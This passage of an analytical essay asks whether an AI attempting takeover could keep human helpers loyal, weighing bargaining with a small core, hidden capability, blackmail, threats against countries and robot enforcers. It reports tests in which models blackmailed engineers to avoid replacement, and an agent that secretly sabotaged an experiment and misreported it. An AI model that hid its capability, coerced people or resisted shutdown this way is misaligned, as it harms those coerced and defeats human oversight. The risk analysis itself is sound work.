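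The theorem treats humanity as a single bargaining party and shows only that an acceptable division exists. An AI with enough bargaining power could still push people's share down towards what they would get if talks failed. Mohseni also assumes that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, and that people's ability to harm AI shrinks relative to the AI's output.

By the same reasoning, a small core has better prospects than humanity as a whole. Suppose the AI needs ten people, and they would be better off serving it if they got just over a millionth of its resources. Giving them that share would benefit the AI until it was 99.9999% independent. Mohseni computed a less extreme case, in which 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. This group stays better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI does not care about them. For the rest of the population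 to stay better off, the AI must care about them a great deal even when θ is only 0.5, though this result depends on assuming that they bargain from a weaker position.

The core has this advantage only if nobody else can do its job. Mohseni proves that when an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, competition drives the price down until each group gets no more than it would without a deal. Ten electricians in a city with thousands of other electricians would therefore have little power over the AI. They would have much more if they were the only people with access to its servers, or if everyone who could do the work refused to undercut the others.

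The core's interests therefore conflict with its orders. If the AI tells its members to install the robots that will replace them, they may refuse to install the last few. Mohseni models this as a choice to stop the AI's progress after a first period. People stop it when they expect a worse deal later than they have now, even if continuing could make both sides better off. In a computed example, such wasteful stops occur in 65% of the combinations of later independence and bargaining power when the AI does not care about people. The share rises to 86% when it cares moderately, because it treats people better in the first period and they have more to lose.

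An AI could avoid such a stop by hiding its progress. Mohseni shows that if people would halt an AI they knew to be highly capable, all highly capable AIs will hide their ability, as long as there are not too many of them and hiding takes little effort and is hard enough to detect. An AI might tell its core members that it will need them for another five years, even though the robots will be ready next month. The members could inspect the robots they had built themselves, but they might not know about a factory with another crew.

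### Can an AI make promises it has to keep?

Paying in advance reduces the need for trust. In Myerson's model, a leader who deals with each captain separately has to pay new captains before their first battle to win their confidence. The payment equals what they would expect to earn before the next challenge, so it is five years' pay if challengers come every five years. Paying this much shows them that he has not hired more captains than he will want to keep.

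An AI could afford to pay ten people in advance, but they might not be able to keep the money. After a takeover, the AI could empty their bank accounts, just as La Boétie's tyrant could seize a favourite's estate. The safest advance would be something the AI could not take back, such as a cure for a member's illness. But a member who had already received the whole reward would have less reason to stay, so the AI would have to trust them. Weekly wages avoid this problem by paying for work as it is done, but they don't compensate members for what might happen to them once the work ends.

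The AI could instead promise its supporters a share of its future power. Holden Karnofsky described an early version of this offer in his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagined AIs recruiting people by telling them, "We're probably going to end up in charge somehow", and promising to treat them better afterwards. These allies would rent servers and buy property for the AIs, and the authorities might not notice because everything would officially belong to humans.

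The offer is most attractive to people who think the AI will win without them, since having helped it could then save their lives. But an AI that would win anyway has little need for their help and little reason to reward it later. If the AI does need them, they can defeat it by refusing, so they have much less reason to want its protection. A recruit might accept anyway, fearing that somebody else will help the AI if he does not. The AI could create that fear by approaching many people and telling each that the others had nearly agreed.

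AIs may have better ways than humans to make binding promises, at least to one another. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes games in which the players are programs that can read one another's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would normally gain by betraying the other. These programs can cooperate even there, because each can read in the other's code that it will return cooperation and punish betrayal. Language models can already play such games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about the programs.

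This helps less when one of the parties is a person. A core member has no code to show the AI, and cannot tell from the billions of numbers inside a language model whether it will keep its word. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that even between programs, the early methods were brittle because they required the code to match exactly, and that cryptographic commitments bring their own security risks. A program could reliably release money from a locked account on a fixed date, but it could not stop the AI's robots from taking whatever the member bought with the money.

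Current AI agents also have a poor record of keeping promises. In the simulated markets studied in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents made 525 checkable promises to send money or goods. They kept 57% of the promises in emails classed as misaligned and 32% of those in neutral emails. An AI may thus keep its promises to partners in wrongdoing more often than those to ordinary customers, but still not reliably. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines a related failure, in which an agent promises to do something later that it has no means of doing. Some of these failures may come from poor memory or planning. A stronger AI would have fewer of them, but better memory and planning would not give it a reason to keep its promises.

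The most promising commitment would be a change in the AI's own goals. A human ruler cannot decide to love his captains because it would help him recruit them, but an AI might be able to retrain itself to care about ten particular people. Mohseni's results suggest that it would not have to care very much. If an independent AI produces κ from each unit of resources, and *b* measures people's welfare before AI, then the weight it puts on their welfare must be more than

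κ*h*/(κ*h* + *b*).

This weight, which ranges from 0 to 1, approaches 1 for a very capable AI if people need a third of the resources, but is much smaller if they need only a millionth.

The core would still have to verify the change. Its members could hire experts and check which version of the AI was running on the servers they maintained, which is more than an ordinary user could do. But they would also need to know that the AI would not undo the change, or hand over to a successor that lacked it, once it could run on hardware they did not control. Mohseni advises people to build such commitments while they can still stop the AI, because it may later be able to outthink whatever is supposed to enforce them.

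### When the core becomes the master

The core's surest protection is the ability to hurt the AI. But members who can hurt the AI can also sell it, switch it off or give it orders. For example, the crew that looks after its servers could cut the power, let the police in, or disconnect the machines from the internet and demand that the AI work for them.

Political scientists call the human version of this problem the guardianship dilemma, because an army strong enough to protect a government is strong enough to overthrow it. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that the danger is smaller than it seems when the government has a powerful enemy. Soldiers who overthrew the government would then have to defeat that enemy themselves, so a stronger enemy gives them more reason to stay loyal. An AI's loyal core might hesitate for the same reason. If its members seized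 the AI while the police were looking for them, they would turn it against themselves just when they needed its help.

But soldiers can also be disloyal by doing nothing. Paine (2022) points out that an army can decline to defend a ruler against an uprising, and that competent armies often survive a change of regime, so they have little reason to save the old one. The members of an AI's core would not have to defeat the police if they could make a deal with them, and technicians who could explain how the AI worked would have a lot to offer. The AI might try to prevent this by involving them in crimes too serious for a pardon, much as guilt binds La Boétie's six thousand to their patrons. A government that wanted the AI badly enough could still pardon them.

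Capturing the AI would be harder than betraying it, because the captors would have to make it obey. They could punish it by cutting the power but could not easily tell whether it was doing what they asked, which is the opposite of the AI's problem with them. An AI that managed their money and planned their defence would have many chances to mislead them, and might persuade one of them to set it free. Still, it would be working under threat for people it had meant to use.

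Rulers protect themselves against their guards by dividing their armies, and an AI could similarly keep copies of itself at several sites with separate crews. Suppose each crew has a 5% chance of betraying the AI in a given year. With one site, the AI has a 5% chance of losing everything that year. With five sites whose crews act independently, the chance of losing all of them is about one in three million, but the chance that at least one crew betrays it rises to 23%. A single betrayal could expose the whole operation, and the police might then find the other sites or persuade their crews to surrender.

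They also make each crew less important. If the AI can lose any site without much harm, no crew can punish it for breaking a promise unless the crews can find one another and act together. The AI would then be safer from its core, but the core's members would have less reason to trust it and more reason to go to the police while they still had something to offer.

A small loyal core can therefore be the last link, with no further enforcer, as long as the AI and the core's members need each other and could seriously harm each other. But the AI would have to share power with people who could overrule it, and the arrangement would become fragile as soon as they suspected that it could manage without them. The technician at the data centre would face the same punishment for refusing to fix the pump, whichever partner gave the order.

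## Can software or a few powerful assets replace enforcers?

Hurwicz pointed out that some punishments need no human guardian. They therefore don't depend on a loyal core, whose members may have second thoughts. Some car parks have steel spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave by an unauthorised exit. Some tribes in what is now Washington state used to leave an offender without a boat on an island too far out to swim ashore. Hurwicz thought such punishments "perhaps least important" among the ways of enforcing a rule.

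They matter more to an AI without a body, because they contradict premise 3 of the regress, that all of the AI's enforcers are human. If the last enforcer is a device, nobody has to keep it loyal. But people still had to install the spikes and row the offender out to the island. Both punishments also work by stopping people from going somewhere. Spikes at the data centre's exit would keep the technician's car inside, but they would not make the technician repair the cooling pump.

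### Punishing people without hands

An AI that can use computers could expose a person's secrets, block an account, or withhold a service. None of these requires a guard, who might side with the victim. What the AI can gain by threatening such harm depends on whether the harm would happen once or continue from month to month.

Suppose the AI knows a secret that would do the technician $20,000 worth of damage if it came out. This is a powerful threat for getting a single favour, since the technician should agree to anything less bad for him than losing $20,000. It is much weaker for getting regular work, because the AI will still have the secret next month and can make the same threat again, so a month of obedience only delays the loss by a month. If the technician discounts the future by 1% a month, that delay is worth about $200 to him. He will refuse the work if its effort and unpleasantness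 are as bad for him as losing $1,000 a month.

More generally, a threat to do harm *H* once can extract a single payment of up to *H*, but only about (*r* + *p*)*H* a month, where *r* is the monthly discount rate and *p* is the chance each month that the threat will disappear. If the technician thinks the police have a 5% chance of shutting the AI down in any month, delaying the harm by a month is worth almost $1,200 to him, and he does the work. Hope of rescue therefore makes a blackmailed worker more obedient, unlike a hired guard, who becomes less loyal.

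The AI could get more by promising to delete the secret after a year. Twelve months of work would cost the technician about $12,000, which is less than the $20,000 he would lose through exposure. But the promise works only if he believes it, and he cannot check whether the AI has kept a copy.

Blocking a person's bank account keeps harming them, but only until the bank's staff unblock it. The staff decide when to do that, and they have no reason to help the AI once they know what it is doing.

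An AI can get regular work from the technician by threatening to withhold a service he needs every month. Suppose he runs a small business through the AI's software and makes $1,500 a month from it. He would do $1,000 worth of work each month to keep the software, as long as he had no other supplier. If he could switch, the AI could demand no more than the cost of switching. This arrangement is close to paying him a wage and would appeal to an AI for the same reasons.

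### What AI agents have tried

AI models have made threats in experiments. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of 16 models from several developers inside a fictional company. In the best-known test, a model with access to internal emails learned that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers left it only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die.

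The researchers called the second scenario extremely contrived and said that real deployments usually offer a model more alternatives. The experiments measured only whether a model would make a threat. No real engineer received one, so the percentages don't measure how often people give in. The engineer could also comply by doing nothing, whereas an AI that needs its pump repaired has to get somebody to do skilled work.

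Anthropic has since greatly reduced this behaviour in its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of it to safety training that consisted mainly of chat conversations and did not cover models using software tools on their own. Training a model on thousands of examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations cut misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on scenarios like the test, but it misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. A low blackmail score is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave in situations its developers did not foresee.

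*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports other kinds of misconduct, including secret changes to code and help with concealing fraud, in simulations with 14 newer models. The researchers looked for scenarios that would bring out bad behaviour, so their results show what these models can do, but not how often they do it in ordinary use.

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun put pressure on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, after he rejected code it had submitted. Matplotlib is a free plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) recounts how the agent researched Shambaugh and published an article accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. Lynch and colleagues describe this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

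The agent's anonymous operator later said that nobody had told it to attack Shambaugh. In a follow-up post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The agent published an apology, and its account became inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down.

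The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a more elaborate attempt in July 2026, during a test of hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented several online identities and used them to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, and it could not establish when the agent understood that its targets were real.

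Each agent wanted a single approval from a volunteer and had little to threaten the volunteer with, so the two cases are weak evidence of what an AI with a damaging secret could achieve. They do illustrate that people may switch off an AI before it can carry out its threats. AISI stopped all its test runs within an hour of the alert, and MJ Rathbun's operator could have stopped that agent at any time.

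### What ransomware gangs can collect

Ransomware gangs have much more experience of coercing people through computers. They encrypt an organisation's data so its staff can't use it, or steal the data and threaten to publish it. Many gangs do both. Like the AI with the technician's secret, they have to persuade victims that giving in will end the threat.

Victims have good reason to doubt that criminals will delete stolen data after being paid. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that police took down a gang called LockBit in February 2024 and found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. Many advisers had recommended paying LockBit because it had a strong financial incentive to keep its word. In June 2026, a newer gang stole records about the customers of Klue, a software company. Somebody reportedly paid to have the records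 deleted, but a second criminal group turned out to have samples of them.

Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, found that fewer of its clients paid in the second quarter of 2026 than ever before. When a gang had only stolen data, 15% paid. The median payment across all cases was $150,000, half that of the previous quarter, but a few very large payments raised the average to almost $1.9 million. Coveware by Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* reports that the share of victims who paid fell with each of seven annual figures, from 77% to 24%. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports a similar fall, from 79% in 2022 to 29% in 2025, using data from the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis.

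Many victims still pay when attackers encrypt their data. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports that 48% of these victims paid, about the same as the average over four years. Sophos and Coveware count different groups of victims, so the gap between 48% and Coveware's 15% is only suggestive, but it fits the technician's calculation. A company that can't use its data loses money every day until it pays or restores a backup, while a company that pays to keep stolen data private may have to pay again.

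A ransomware gang can do well even if most victims refuse to pay. Computing reports that total ransomware revenue barely changed as payment rates fell, because the average payment rose. A low success rate might also be enough for an AI that needed a few technicians and did not mind which. But if it blackmailed 100 technicians and 15 gave in, the other 85 would know about the blackmail and have no reason to keep quiet.

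Money suits an extortionist because a victim can send it in minutes and the extortionist can see that it has arrived. The victim doesn't have to do anything well or keep cooperating after paying. An AI could use blackmail to raise money and then pay workers with it, but if it blackmailed people into doing the work, it would have to maintain the threat for as long as it needed them.

### Threats against whole countries

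A high-leverage asset allows very few people, or even none, to threaten very many. It might be a weapon or a system on which many lives depend. An AI that controlled such an asset could threaten a government and leave the government to keep people at work, so the AI would not have to find a secret about each technician. The AI would still need a large pyramid of enforcers, but the state would already have recruited, trained and paid them.

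The closest human precedent is a state with nuclear weapons. In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann examined 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded that another state change something and threatened to use force if it refused. Because some states made threats jointly, the episodes include 242 pairs of challenger and target. They counted a threat as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

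Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded in 10 of 49 cases, or 20%, while those without them succeeded in 32%. Nuclear challengers succeeded in only 16% of cases against targets without nuclear weapons. After Sechser and Fuhrmann adjusted for factors such as conventional military strength and the importance of the issue, the gap between nuclear and other challengers was not statistically significant. The evidence suggests that nuclear weapons add little to such threats, not that they weaken them.

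Several of the failed threats made demands similar to those an AI would make of a government. Israel threatened Lebanon in 1970 and 1972 to make it suppress or expel Palestinian fighters. In the 1980s, South Africa threatened five neighbouring countries to make them stop supporting African National Congress rebels. Israel and South Africa both had nuclear weapons, but neither could get other governments to control people on its behalf.

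Success rates can be misleading because a strong state may demand more than a weak one. A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, imagines 500 crises in which a strong state makes a 90% demand and 500 in which a weak state makes a 30% demand. If targets accept half the demands in each group, the success rates are equal even though the strong state gets far more. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for a related bias and found that nuclear states were less likely than others to make demands about territory or leadership. This makes it less likely that nuclear states failed because they chose disputes over harder issues, but the finding doesn't measure how much they demanded within each kind of dispute.

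Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both sides of this debate neglect how crises begin. A state that could have avoided a crisis but went ahead has already taken its opponent's weapons into account, so those weapons don't predict who will win. A target surprised by a threat has had no such choice, so a large nuclear advantage should help the challenger. An earlier version of their paper, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), found that nuclear threats of this general kind succeeded 30% of the time. An AI's first threat would probably be a surprise and might well work, but by the tenth the government would have had time to prepare.

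Most demands in these studies were for a single concession, such as withdrawing troops or releasing hostages. An AI that wanted its hardware maintained would need the government to comply every week for years, and the government would spend those years looking for a way to disarm it.

Sechser and Fuhrmann consider nuclear threats much more credible in self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. An AI might likewise find it easier to stop people from switching it off than to make them work. But preventing a shutdown is not enough if the AI cannot maintain itself. Even if nobody cuts the power to the cooling pump, the servers will overheat if the pump breaks and nobody repairs it.

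### Collecting taxes from the air

Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) came closer to securing regular obedience with a few powerful machines. It took over military control of Iraq in October 1922, two years after a revolt that cost Britain £40 million to suppress. According to Corum's *Air Control*, its aircraft attacked tribes that raided caravans and bombed several that refused to pay their taxes. Tax compliance eventually reached a level the British found satisfactory.

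Sometimes the threat of bombing was enough. In 1933, Yemeni raiders stole livestock and took hostages from a tribe in the British protectorate of Aden. When the British threatened to bomb them, the raiders returned the animals, the hostages and the ransom money they had collected. The BBC's *The 1920s British air bombing campaign in Iraq* describes the strategy as a pragmatic success for the British government, which held Iraq with a handful of squadrons and a small force of troops.

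This is better evidence for a remote coercer than the nuclear cases, because taxes have to be paid repeatedly. But Corum shows that the RAF had a lot of help on the ground. Besides its eight squadrons, it had four companies of armoured cars and 5,000 local soldiers. The government announced that it had withdrawn the British army from Iraq, without drawing attention to the Indian army brigades that replaced it, at least one of which stayed until the 1930s. By 1926, the new Iraqi army also had six infantry battalions and four cavalry regiments.

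It is hard to tell how much the aircraft would have achieved alone. Corum notes that the RAF was fighting for its survival as a separate service and had reason to exaggerate its part. Gray, in *RAF Air Policing over Iraq*, warns against drawing shallow conclusions from the campaign. Still, fear of bombing evidently persuaded some people to pay who would otherwise have refused.

Taxes are also easier to enforce than skilled work. An official can count coins or sheep and report a shortfall, and a tribe can pay in full even if it hates the government. But a technician who hates the AI can turn up every day and still do the job badly.

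### Would the AI damage its own supply chain?

An AI that carries out a threat against a large population may destroy something it needs. Sechser and Fuhrmann raise this problem for nuclear states, which might destroy the territory they want. People believe a threat when they expect the coercer to be better off carrying it out than doing nothing. If miners stopped digging quartz and the AI responded by devastating their region, it would permanently lose the mine and everything else the region made for it.

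The AI could threaten a place that contributes nothing to its hardware. But if tens of millions of people sustain today's AI, as Cotra guesses, it would have difficulty finding a large target that none of them depended on. The miners would also care less about a threat to strangers. Carrying out the threat would turn other governments against the AI, much as Sechser and Fuhrmann expect a nuclear attack to unite other states against the attacker.

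The AI might make its threat more believable by making the punishment automatic, like the spikes in the car park. It would then be unable to change its mind or correct a mistake. If the arrangement had a 0.5% chance of going off by accident each month, it would have a 45% chance of doing so within ten years.

An AI about to be shut down would have little left to lose, so people might believe almost any threat it made. They would be much less likely to believe that it would wreck its own supply chain over a minor offense, such as a technician taking too long a break.

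### What about one careless technician?

A threat against a whole town is poorly suited to preventing disobedience at work, most of which is small and frequent. If each of 1,000 workers independently has a 0.1% chance of disobeying on a given day, at least one will disobey on about 63% of days. An AI that carried out its threat each time would soon have nobody left to threaten, but if it waited for a mass refusal, each worker could slack off as long as the others kept working.

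The AI could combine the asset with smaller punishments. It might block one technician's bank account and threaten to use the asset against the bank if anyone unblocked it. The bank's managers would then enforce the block out of fear, and the AI would not need a guard to watch them. But they would have to believe that it would do something terrible over one customer's account, which brings back the problem of credibility. If they unblocked the account anyway, the AI would have to carry out the threat or reveal that it had been bluffing.

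A collective threat could also make the technician's neighbours punish him for refusing to work. The main weakness of mutual enforcement is that a guard in a ring of coerced guards has little reason of his own to punish a colleague who has harmed only the AI. But if the whole town will suffer when a technician refuses, his neighbours gain from punishing him, and they may drag him back to work without any further orders.

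The neighbours would keep doing this only if they thought obedience would protect them. If the AI punished the town for an honest mistake, they would have less reason to continue. They would also be safer if somebody disabled the asset, so anyone with a plausible plan to disable it could expect their help. The threat would give the whole town a common enemy, and the AI would have to watch for a plot among thousands of people instead of a dozen guards.

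### Repairs that fail later

A technician who is afraid to refuse can still repair the pump so that it breaks down again in six months. The AI would then have to tell sabotage from bad luck. Suppose 5% of technicians are saboteurs. Half of the pumps they repair fail within a year, compared with 10% of those repaired honestly. When a pump fails, the chance that a saboteur repaired it is

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 21%.

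If the AI punished a technician for every failed pump, it would punish almost four honest people for each saboteur. Honest technicians would learn to avoid difficult repairs and hide their mistakes, and the AI would get worse information about its own hardware.

An AI could learn more by keeping records. If three pumps repaired by the same technician all failed, the chance that he was a saboteur would rise to 87%. The AI would never lose track of such a pattern, but it would find it only after three pumps had failed. It could also watch each repair through a camera, have another technician inspect the result, or plant faults to see who reported them, as in Rahman's secret tests. These methods would work well for routine jobs that the AI understood better than the technician did, but less well for a fault inside a machine that only one person had opened.

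In one simulation run by Lynch and colleagues, an AI agent showed how this kind of sabotage can work. The agent objected to an experiment, secretly made it ineffective, and reported that the experiment had run normally. It admitted this only after its supervisor asked direct questions, and a human technician might not admit it even then.

The asset adds little here because threatening a whole town doesn't help the AI find out who damaged the pump. A worse punishment can make up for a low chance of detection, but only if the AI punishes the right person often enough to make honesty worthwhile.

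### The people who look after the asset

The RAF's bombers needed pilots, mechanics and people to guard the airfields. Any of them could have refused to work, and they had some freedom in how they did their jobs. An RAF flight commander in India, who had orders to bomb any assembly of ten people, recalled finding nine and bombing them because that was "within ten per cent". Another officer might have spared a group of 11. Britain dealt with both problems through ranks, pay and courts martial, which are part of an ordinary chain of human enforcers.

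An AI with a high-leverage asset would face the same custodian problem. Even if software controls the asset, people probably supply its power, replace its parts and have keys to the building. If those custodians need enforcers, the regress begins again, but with far fewer people, which is the asset's main advantage. An AI that needed 50 custodians instead of 111,111 enforcers could choose them carefully and pay them extremely well.

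In the earlier example, paying a custodian $16,000 a month would outbid a $50,000 bribe. At that rate, 50 custodians would cost less than $10 million a year. But a threatened government would offer much more than $50,000 to anyone who could end the threat. To outbid a $10 million bribe, the AI would have to pay each custodian about $2.8 million a month, or $1.7 billion a year for all 50. A very rich AI might manage that, but it would also have to convince the custodians that they would live to spend the money.

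If any one custodian can disable the asset, the AI needs nearly all of them to be extremely reliable. With 50 custodians, it would have at least an even chance of getting through a year only if each custodian had no more than about a 0.12% chance of turning against it each month. A design that required several people to act together would be safer for the AI, but those people already work in the same place and could easily coordinate.

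The AI could ask less of custodians it deceived. They would not have to hurt anyone or do anything unusual, only carry out ordinary maintenance for what they took to be an ordinary employer. This might work for years while the AI kept quiet. But a threat has no effect until the AI tells somebody about it, and the custodians would probably hear of it soon after the government did. The arrangement would fail the third test for ending the chain, because the AI could not use the asset without revealing whom the custodians served.

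The AI could also threaten the custodians with the asset itself, since they and their families might live within its reach. Such a threat would need no further enforcer, so it could in principle end the regress. But the custodians know better than anyone how the asset works, so they could try to disable it instead of obeying, an option that others under threat might not have.

A stolen secret comes closer to Hurwicz's island, since it needs no pilot or mechanic. The AI could keep copies in several data centres, so a technician who shut down one would not destroy the rest. But the AI could more easily use a secret to extract one payment than years of work. For an asset that could threaten a whole country, the AI would need custodians it could trust, or machines that could maintain and defend the asset without them.

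## Would armed robots end the chain?

In *Reflections on Violence*, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt (1969) argued that no government had ever rested on violence alone, and that even a totalitarian ruler needed a secret police and its informers. She thought only robot soldiers could free a ruler from needing helpers, by letting "one man with a pushbutton" destroy whomever he pleased.

Arendt distinguished power, which comes from people acting together and so needs numbers, from violence, which needs tools and can up to a point do without numbers. Governments have always had far better weapons than their subjects, so she thought improving the weapons made hardly any difference, and what mattered was whether soldiers would use them. Once soldiers stop obeying, the weapons can pass to the rebels, which sometimes took only a few hours in the Hungarian Revolution. When student protests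 shook France in 1968, President de Gaulle went to see his generals at night and won their support with concessions, because commands would not have been enough. Arendt thought even slave owners depended less on superior weapons than on the solidarity of other slave owners.

A ruler with rifles still needs soldiers who are willing to fire them. An armed robot doesn't need a soldier to fire it, and it has no relatives in the crowd. If an AI controlled such robots, premise 3 of the regress, that all of the AI's enforcers are human, would be false. Unlike a deceived guard, a robot under the AI's direct control would also stay at its post after everyone had learned who was giving the orders.

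But Arendt's pushbutton destroys people, and an AI with a broken cooling pump needs a living technician to repair it. She accepted that a gun produces the "most instant and perfect obedience", so a robot could presumably make the technician start the repair, but the technician could still do it badly. Arendt thought Stalin's officials gave up terror because they realised it would paralyse the country, and that his methods had wrecked attempts at rational economic development.

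Arendt also cited M. W. Thring's 1968 forecast that robots would make human soldiers "completely obsolete" within a very few years, but armies still recruit people almost sixty years later.

### When soldiers no longer have to agree

Forethought argued in 2025 that AI could remove the check Arendt described. Dictators now need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. AI systems could replace them all and be loyal to a single person. The argument is mainly about human plotters, such as heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies. It assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025.

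Forethought describes four ways to get control of a robot army. A head of state could insist on robots that follow even his illegal orders. A developer could give the robots a secret loyalty that the army's tests fail to detect. Someone with much better hacking skills than everyone else could seize robots the army had already deployed. Or a small group could rapidly build its own force in secret. The plotters might not need every robot, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening.

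An AI acting for itself could try most of this. It could make the robots secretly loyal to itself, or hack them. Forethought expects that a human who staged a coup with deceptively misaligned AI, which only pretends to share its user's goals, might rule only until the AI seized power. But either method would give the AI an army only after a state had deployed one. To build its own, the AI would need factories and would again depend on the people who work in them.

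An AI also lacks a head of state's authority. A president can openly ask for obedient robots, citing his command of the armed forces, and can press for quick deployment during a crisis. An AI that made the same request would reveal its intentions.

The robots in Forethought's argument can replace manual labourers as well as soldiers, which is why strikes might achieve nothing after the coup. An AI with such robots would not need to coerce a technician to fix a pump, because a robot could do it. Robot enforcers therefore matter to the regress only if robots can guard people before they can do those people's jobs. While robots can do only the first, a few battalions of them might be enough to capture a capital, but not to guard every miner and electrician who keeps the AI running.

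### How many people does each robot need?

A simple model can illustrate when robots would shorten the chain. Suppose one robot can keep *g* people at work and needs *m* people to keep it running. If those *m* people would also rather not serve the AI, the robots have to guard them too. Each robot then leaves *g* − *m* people for the AI's other work, so the robots help only if *g* is greater than *m*.

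With *g* = 10 and *m* = 3, each robot leaves seven people to work on pumps, mines and power stations. If *m* is 12 instead, each robot needs two more people than it can control. A thousand such robots would keep 10,000 people at work but need 12,000 to look after them. Adding another thousand would double the shortfall to 4,000 people.

| People needed per robot (*m*), with *g* = 10 | People left for other work per robot | Robots needed to control a million other workers | People maintaining the robots |
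|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9 | 111,111 | 111,111 |
| 3 | 7 | 142,857 | 428,571 |
| 9 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 9,000,000 |
| 12 | −2 | No finite number | No finite number |

The arithmetic is the same as for the pyramid of human enforcers, with *g*/*m* as the span of control. When *m* is 1, the AI needs 111,111 maintainers, as many people as the human pyramid needs with a span of ten. When *m* is 3, it needs almost four times as many. So even robots that pass the test can require more people than human guards would.

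The AI might still prefer the robots because they change what people have to do. In *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), an Amor Mundi essay on Arendt and drones, Roger Berkowitz argues that no tyrant is fully autonomous, since somebody must build, program and maintain the drones. But he adds that programmers and electricians can justify their jobs to themselves far more easily than soldiers or secret agents who arrest and kill dissenters.

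An AI could therefore fill more of these jobs by paying ordinary wages. If it has to coerce a fraction *c* of the maintainers, the robots help whenever *g* is greater than *cm*. Even with *m* = 12, they would help if half the maintainers were willing, since each robot would guard the other six and could keep four more people at work. But to control a million workers, the AI would need 250,000 robots and three million maintainers, half of them on its payroll. It would do better to offer the million workers more money, unless they refused to work for it at any price.

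The size of *m* depends mostly on how often robots break down. In the debate with Cotra, Lee said that a prototype robot runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades.

Suppose each repair takes a mechanic a 40-hour week, and a robot spends as long charging as it does working. Keeping one post occupied then takes two robots. If each breaks down once a week, the post needs two mechanics. If each breaks down every day, it needs 14, more than the ten people it guards. If each breaks down only once a year, one mechanic can look after 26 posts. These figures leave out the people who make batteries and spare parts, so the full value of *m* would be higher.

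### Whoever controls the workshop

Besides refusing to work, the mechanics can disable the robots while repairing them, so the AI needs some way to prevent sabotage. It could post a robot in the workshop. The robots would then guard the mechanics who keep them running, with no human enforcer above either group.

This loop is stronger than a ring of coerced guards, because a robot has no sympathy for the mechanics unless its software gives it some. The AI also doesn't need to deceive the robot about what the other robots will do. But if the mechanics refuse to work, the robots gradually stop.

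If each robot breaks down at random about once a week, half will have stopped working after five days of a strike by the mechanics. After 30 days, about 14 out of every 1,000 will still be working. If each robot breaks down only about once a year, half will still be working after eight months. The mechanics would have to hold out against armed machines all that time, and the AI could extend it by keeping spare robots in storage.

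Reliable robots therefore help the AI in two ways, because it needs fewer mechanics and can hold out longer without them. A thousand robots that break down once a year would need only about 20 mechanics. But if nobody else could do the repairs, these mechanics would have the same hold over the AI as a loyal core, and the same reason to fear being replaced. The AI could threaten to kill any mechanic who joined a strike, but killing one would leave only 19 people who could repair the robots.

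The AI could also check a mechanic's repair to a robot more easily than a technician's repair to a pump, because the repaired robot can go through its movements while the AI compares them with those of other robots. But a fault that appeared only after months would be as hard to trace as one in a pump.

Robots are most promising for guarding a small group. If an AI had a high-leverage asset with 50 custodians, robots at seven posts could control both the custodians and the mechanics. If each robot broke down once a week, this would take 14 robots and 14 mechanics. The AI could buy or steal 14 robots much more easily than 143,000. But with only 14, a few days of bad luck or determined sabotage could leave the asset unguarded.

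The last link in the chain is then control of the workshop that repairs the robots. Its staff form a loyal core if they work willingly. If they work out of fear, the robots depend on the same people they coerce, and the arrangement lasts only while the robots can outlast a strike. To do without the staff, the AI would need robots that could repair one another.

### Can robots repair robots?

Lee had already raised a regress about this more than a decade earlier, in a Vox article that Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) reports on. Lee argued that machines depend on people for energy, raw materials and repairs. Robots that could build, fix and supply all the world's machines would be "fantastically complex", so still more robots would have to service them. Living things avoid this problem because they are built from relatively simple cells that copy themselves,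 and robots have nothing similar.

Lee's regress resembles the enforcer regress, but robots don't need a motive to repair each other. A chain of specialised machines would never end if each needed a more complicated one to fix it. A general-purpose robot could end the chain by repairing another robot of the same model, much as doctors can treat other doctors.

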